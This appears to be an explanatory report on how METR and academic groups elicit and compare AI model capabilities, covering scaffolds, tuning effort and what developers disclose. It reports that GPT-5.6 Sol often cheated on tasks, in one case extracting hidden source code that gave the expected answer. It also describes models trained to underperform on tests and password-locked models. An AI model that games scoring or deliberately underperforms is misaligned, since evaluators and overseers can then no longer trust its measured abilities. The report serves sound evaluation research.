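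The most convincing evidence that scaffolds help one model more than another is a difference that appears both with a shared scaffold and with equal tuning. The HELM results come close to this. With the same step-by-step prompt for every model, Qwen3 4B gained 11.2 points and o3-mini gained 1.8. With each model's best prompting method, the gains were 12.6 and 2.3. Unequal tuning can't explain that difference. A more likely explanation is that o3-mini, the only reasoning model of the six, already worked through problems step by step without the prompt.

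## How do METR, academic groups and AI companies report elicitation?

Aali and colleagues could rule out unequal tuning because they set the number of trials for each model themselves. People reading scores from other testers have to rely on what those testers disclose. METR has described its methods in some detail since 2024, and its reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models show what kind of information those companies provide.

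### METR's 2024 guidelines

In March 2024, METR published example guidelines for measuring what a model can do. The guidelines aim for a score that reflects what people could get from the model with moderate further work, without the tester having to do all of that work. METR gave three reasons not to simply test a model as it comes. If a developer publishes the parameters or a thief steals them, other people can modify the model. If a model has many users, some of them will find better prompts and tools. A developer could also train a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while it keeps most of the abilities the test is meant to measure.

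The tester first trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best scaffold available. The scaffold must at least let the model reason before acting, run commands and keep working on tasks too long for its context window. The tester then runs the agent on a development set and tries to fix the most important causes of failure. The tester treats failures that remain on the test set differently depending on their type.

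| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | The scaffold accidentally cuts off the task's instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such failures on the development set |
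| Tradeoff: the fix helps here but may hurt on other tasks | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and leave the rest as failures |

Under METR's guidelines, testers can stop tuning when they have fixed every spurious failure and have either dealt with all the other major failure types or dealt with the top five and found that new ones keep appearing. The rule sets no number of hours, so a model with many faults gets more tuning than a model with few. That may be a fair way to compare a weak model with a strong one, but METR wrote the guidelines to avoid underestimating a single model, and testers can follow them without treating two models alike. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

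Under METR's guidelines, much of the help that a scaffold gives a weak model counts as fixing spurious failures. METR's examples of these failures include simple formatting mistakes and repetitive behaviour, which would probably cover the tiny model in Wang and Huang's study that issued the same bad command 274 times. A tester following the guidelines would fix that fault before reporting any score, so the model would start from a much higher baseline and a scaffold that blocks repeated commands would seem to add little.

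Different models also need different fixes. In 2025, METR staff labelled the causes of 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
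| Other | 1 | 1 |

A scaffold that stops repeated actions could address up to 39% of GPT-4's failures but only 6% of o1's. One that makes the model check its work before submitting could address up to 26% of GPT-4's failures and half of o1's. So which model gains more would depend on which fault the scaffold fixes. But the samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones.

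METR asked testers to declare in writing, when they finish, that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and that any safety margin they have used is large enough to cover what further elicitation or training might add. The same margin suits every model only if further work would help them all equally, so a tester who believes scaffolds help weak models more should give those models a larger margin. METR suggested checking the declarations later by having another team try to beat the result.

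The guidelines also include checks that could expose unequal elicitation. Low success on easy tasks can mean too little elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set can mean that the tuning has overfitted. METR also suggested trying the procedure on a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Testers can run the procedure without the password and measure how much of the hidden ability it recovers. If it recovered nearly all of the ability in a strong model but only half in a weak one, they would know that it worked less well on the weak model.

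### What OpenAI's training added to GPT-4

To help judge how large a safety margin should be, METR tested agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks. The tasks fell into 12 groups, from repairing servers to answering GAIA questions. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, and the agents' scores had levelled off by that point.

Some tests kept the simplest scaffold, with only a command line and Python, and changed the version of GPT-4. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 release solved 30%. METR reports the gain as 26 points (rather than 25, because of rounding) and attributes it to OpenAI's post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text.

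Other tests kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold. METR switched to OpenAI's chat format, added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images, and finally had the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, picked the best one. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of 6 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from about zero to 16 points.

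OpenAI's post-training added about three times as much as METR's scaffold work in points, and about six times as much in log-odds (2.1 against 0.36). Post-training is a form of elicitation, though not a scaffold, and a finished model already includes it. Developers may do very different amounts of it, so a model with a low baseline could be a capable one that had little training for agent work. A scaffold might help that model more than it would help an equally low-scoring model that had plenty of such training.

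The experiment is weak evidence about whether scaffolds helped GPT-3.5 Turbo less than GPT-4. METR developed its techniques mostly on GPT-4 agents and largely reused them for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it acknowledged may have exaggerated the gap between the models. The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the gap, because METR kept some groups of tasks only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, solved at least one task in the group.

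METR also ran two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain software library. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. Even a very simple baseline scaffold can perform badly, which makes gains measured from it look larger.

### How METR tests a model now

METR describes its current procedure for measuring a time horizon in roughly these steps:

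1. Staff get access to the model and learn how it behaves. For an open-weight model, they have to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and does not store METR's private tasks.
2. They run the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and make changes to fix spurious failures.
3. They run the model on a separate, larger test set, with limits on tokens and time.
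4. They look for reward hacks, in which the model gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review them.
5. They check that the model had enough tokens, and calculate its time horizon.

The attempts could in theory finish in about a day, but infrastructure breaks and tasks need repairs, so the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time. Readers can infer little from that figure about how many hours of tuning a given model received.

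METR reports that its elicitation effort varies between models. When it introduced time horizons in March 2025, it had spent around two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models ran in the same scaffolds with at most minor changes. METR described its results as a reasonable lower bound and warned that some models might be somewhat more capable than they appeared.

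Nobody knows how much those extra weeks added. METR estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every 212 days, so if unequal effort doubled one model's horizon, it would look like seven months of progress. A difference that size would barely affect a trend covering six years of releases, but it could reverse the order of two models released a few months apart.

GPT-2's context window was too short for METR's agent scaffold, so METR gave it a score of zero on the longer tasks without running it. This was a safe assumption, because the much stronger GPT-3 also scored zero. When METR moved to its larger task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 horizons it had published. It left out some models because they were no longer available or had been far behind the best models of their time, and others, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because they would have needed large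 changes to the scaffold. METR's newer results therefore don't measure how much a modern scaffold would help a very weak model.

### Are METR's scaffolds too simple?

METR measured most of its time horizons with ReAct and Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model give strategic advice, several copies propose actions and several more compare the proposals. It then carries out only the top-rated action. Sceptics argue that METR's scaffolds must understate what Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can do, because the companies have put far more work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex.

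In February 2026, METR tested this objection on two models. It had already measured horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, and compared the horizons by bootstrapping, which means recalculating them on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe probably did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

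To give the commercial scaffolds a fair chance, the researcher read the transcripts for technical faults wherever Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's scaffold. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and the researcher rescored them. This check could only help the commercial scaffolds, so the finding that they still didn't beat METR's scaffold is more convincing.

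Token budgets could also have held the agents back. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. To check whether this was enough, the researcher plotted each agent's score at lower budgets, counting attempts unfinished at each budget as failures. Opus 4.5's curve with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so the researcher ran it again with 32 million tokens. In preliminary results, the horizon barely changed. A similar curve that measured staff work instead of tokens would show whether unequal tuning matters.

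Some of the commercial scaffolds' failures occurred because they were designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 with Codex often ended by offering to do more work, even though no user was present. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, noticed that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. In several attempts at another task, it used up most of its limited queries to a function with a script that didn't print the results.

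The test is good evidence against the claim that METR should simply switch to the companies' products, but weaker evidence that METR's scaffolds are close to the best available. If the standard error of each comparison was half a doubling of the horizon, for example, METR could have seen a tie even if Claude Code really halved or doubled Opus 4.5's horizon. Claude Code may also be a weak scaffold to compare against, since it came last of nine in the Terminal-Bench 2 results that Lee and colleagues compiled for Opus 4.6. The result could also be different on the suite that Kinniment and colleagues have since reported on, which has longer and more open-ended tasks.

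The researcher also mentions preliminary measurements in which Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe, which would be a crossover if it holds. But this pattern may not carry over to other tasks or later models. On GAIA's Level 2 questions, the planner-actor-rater scaffold, which is similar to Triframe, helped Opus 4.7 much more than GPT-5.5.

### What companies tell METR

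When METR evaluates a company's new model, it depends partly on the company to explain how to get the best performance from it. For its late-2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR obtained a list of assurances, including that OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools "known to drastically improve performance". METR assumed the assurances were true and did not verify them independently. Even if they were true, a technique that added 8 points, as much as METR's own scaffold work had added to GPT-4, might not count as a drastic improvement.

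METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then. The model's programming interface could not return several possible actions for one request, so each action used more tokens, and the limit used for earlier models would have put it at a disadvantage. Tokens beyond the first 5 million made only a modest difference.

The model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold and under an hour with Codex, a difference of more than 1.4 doublings, even though OpenAI named the model after Codex. METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the true gap may be different, but the result makes it less likely that METR was missing a large gain by not using Codex. METR suspects that Codex suits different kinds of work from the tasks in METR's suite.

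METR also recalculated the horizon without seven tasks it judged broken or ambiguous, which raised it by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had found these tasks by looking only at failed attempts, which it called a highly biased procedure. But it made the same correction to GPT-5, whose horizon rose by about as much, so the ratio between the two models hardly changed. Correcting only the newer model would have raised that ratio by about 28%.

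In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol using ReAct. OpenAI provided a guide to setting up Codex, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the safeguards that make it refuse requests. Scaffolds mattered less than cheating. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

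| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest (about 4.6 doublings), a far larger difference than any scaffold effect METR has reported.

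METR believes that the wording of a scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so how testers score cheating can change the sign of a scaffold gain. Suppose a model cheats successfully on 20% of tasks, and a new scaffold leads it to attempt those tasks honestly, and it solves half of them. If cheating counts as failure, the scaffold adds 10 points. If cheating counts as success, the same scaffold removes 10 points. A weaker model that rarely cheats would show almost no change under either rule, so two testers who score cheating differently could reach opposite conclusions about which model gained more.

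Some evaluations rely mainly on the developer's own scores. METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research in September 2026. Its main evidence was Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and earlier information about trends. METR also ran a few of its own tests during 10 business days of access. METR's summary appears in Anthropic's system card, the document a company publishes to describe a new model and its safety tests.

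Scores like these can show that a new model beats its predecessors. To tell whether a scaffold helps the new model more, a reader would also need both models' scores with a plain scaffold and to know how much tuning each received. A developer usually has the most reason to tune scaffolds for its newest model, so if the older scores come from older scaffolds, the comparison will exaggerate how much the model itself improved.

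The companies also have some control over what METR publishes. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the reports on its models. According to METR, OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What academic studies disclose

The academic scaffold studies discussed so far usually either run every model in the same setup or count the trials each model received. This makes their effort easier to compare than METR's, although they usually put less into any one model. The table lists some of these studies alongside METR's.

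| Study | Scaffold | Budget | Tuning effort per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-4 experiment | Four versions, from basic to elaborate | 500,000 tokens per attempt | Mostly on GPT-4; GPT-3.5 Turbo got the same techniques |
| METR, first time horizons | A basic scaffold for most models, another for o1 | Little use of extra computation | Two to three engineer-weeks for each of two models, minor changes for the rest |
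| METR, Claude Code and Codex test | Two scaffolds for each model | 8 or 16 million tokens, with one rerun at 32 million | Minor changes to the commercial scaffolds |
| Pimpale and colleagues | One simple scaffold | 50 messages and 2 million tokens | Same scaffold for all 17 models |
| Aali and colleagues | HELM's standard prompt and four alternatives | 16 trials with one optimiser, 13 with the other | Same for all six models |
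| Qian and colleagues | Scaffolds written by other models | 195 example questions | Usually about five rounds of testing per build |
| Lin and colleagues | One automatically tuned scaffold | Ten rounds of tuning | All on GPT-5.4, none on the other models |

Only some of these designs let a reader compare scaffold gains. Pimpale and colleagues treated their 17 models alike but used only one scaffold, so readers can't calculate a gain. Aali and colleagues published baselines and used equal trials, which allows the comparison. Lin and colleagues tuned only on GPT-5.4, and the other models might have gained more from separate tuning.

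Publishing the number of runs helps readers compare models fairly. Qian and colleagues report 57 builds for GPT-5.4-mini and 15 for Gemini-3.5-flash, so comparing each model's best scaffold would favour GPT-5.4-mini. Readers who know these counts can use the matched runs instead.

Leaderboard compilations like those of Hu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues would be much more useful if they also reported each model's score before tuning, the number of setups tried, and the size of the development set. A reader could then use the number of setups, for example, to estimate how much of one model's lead came from more tries.
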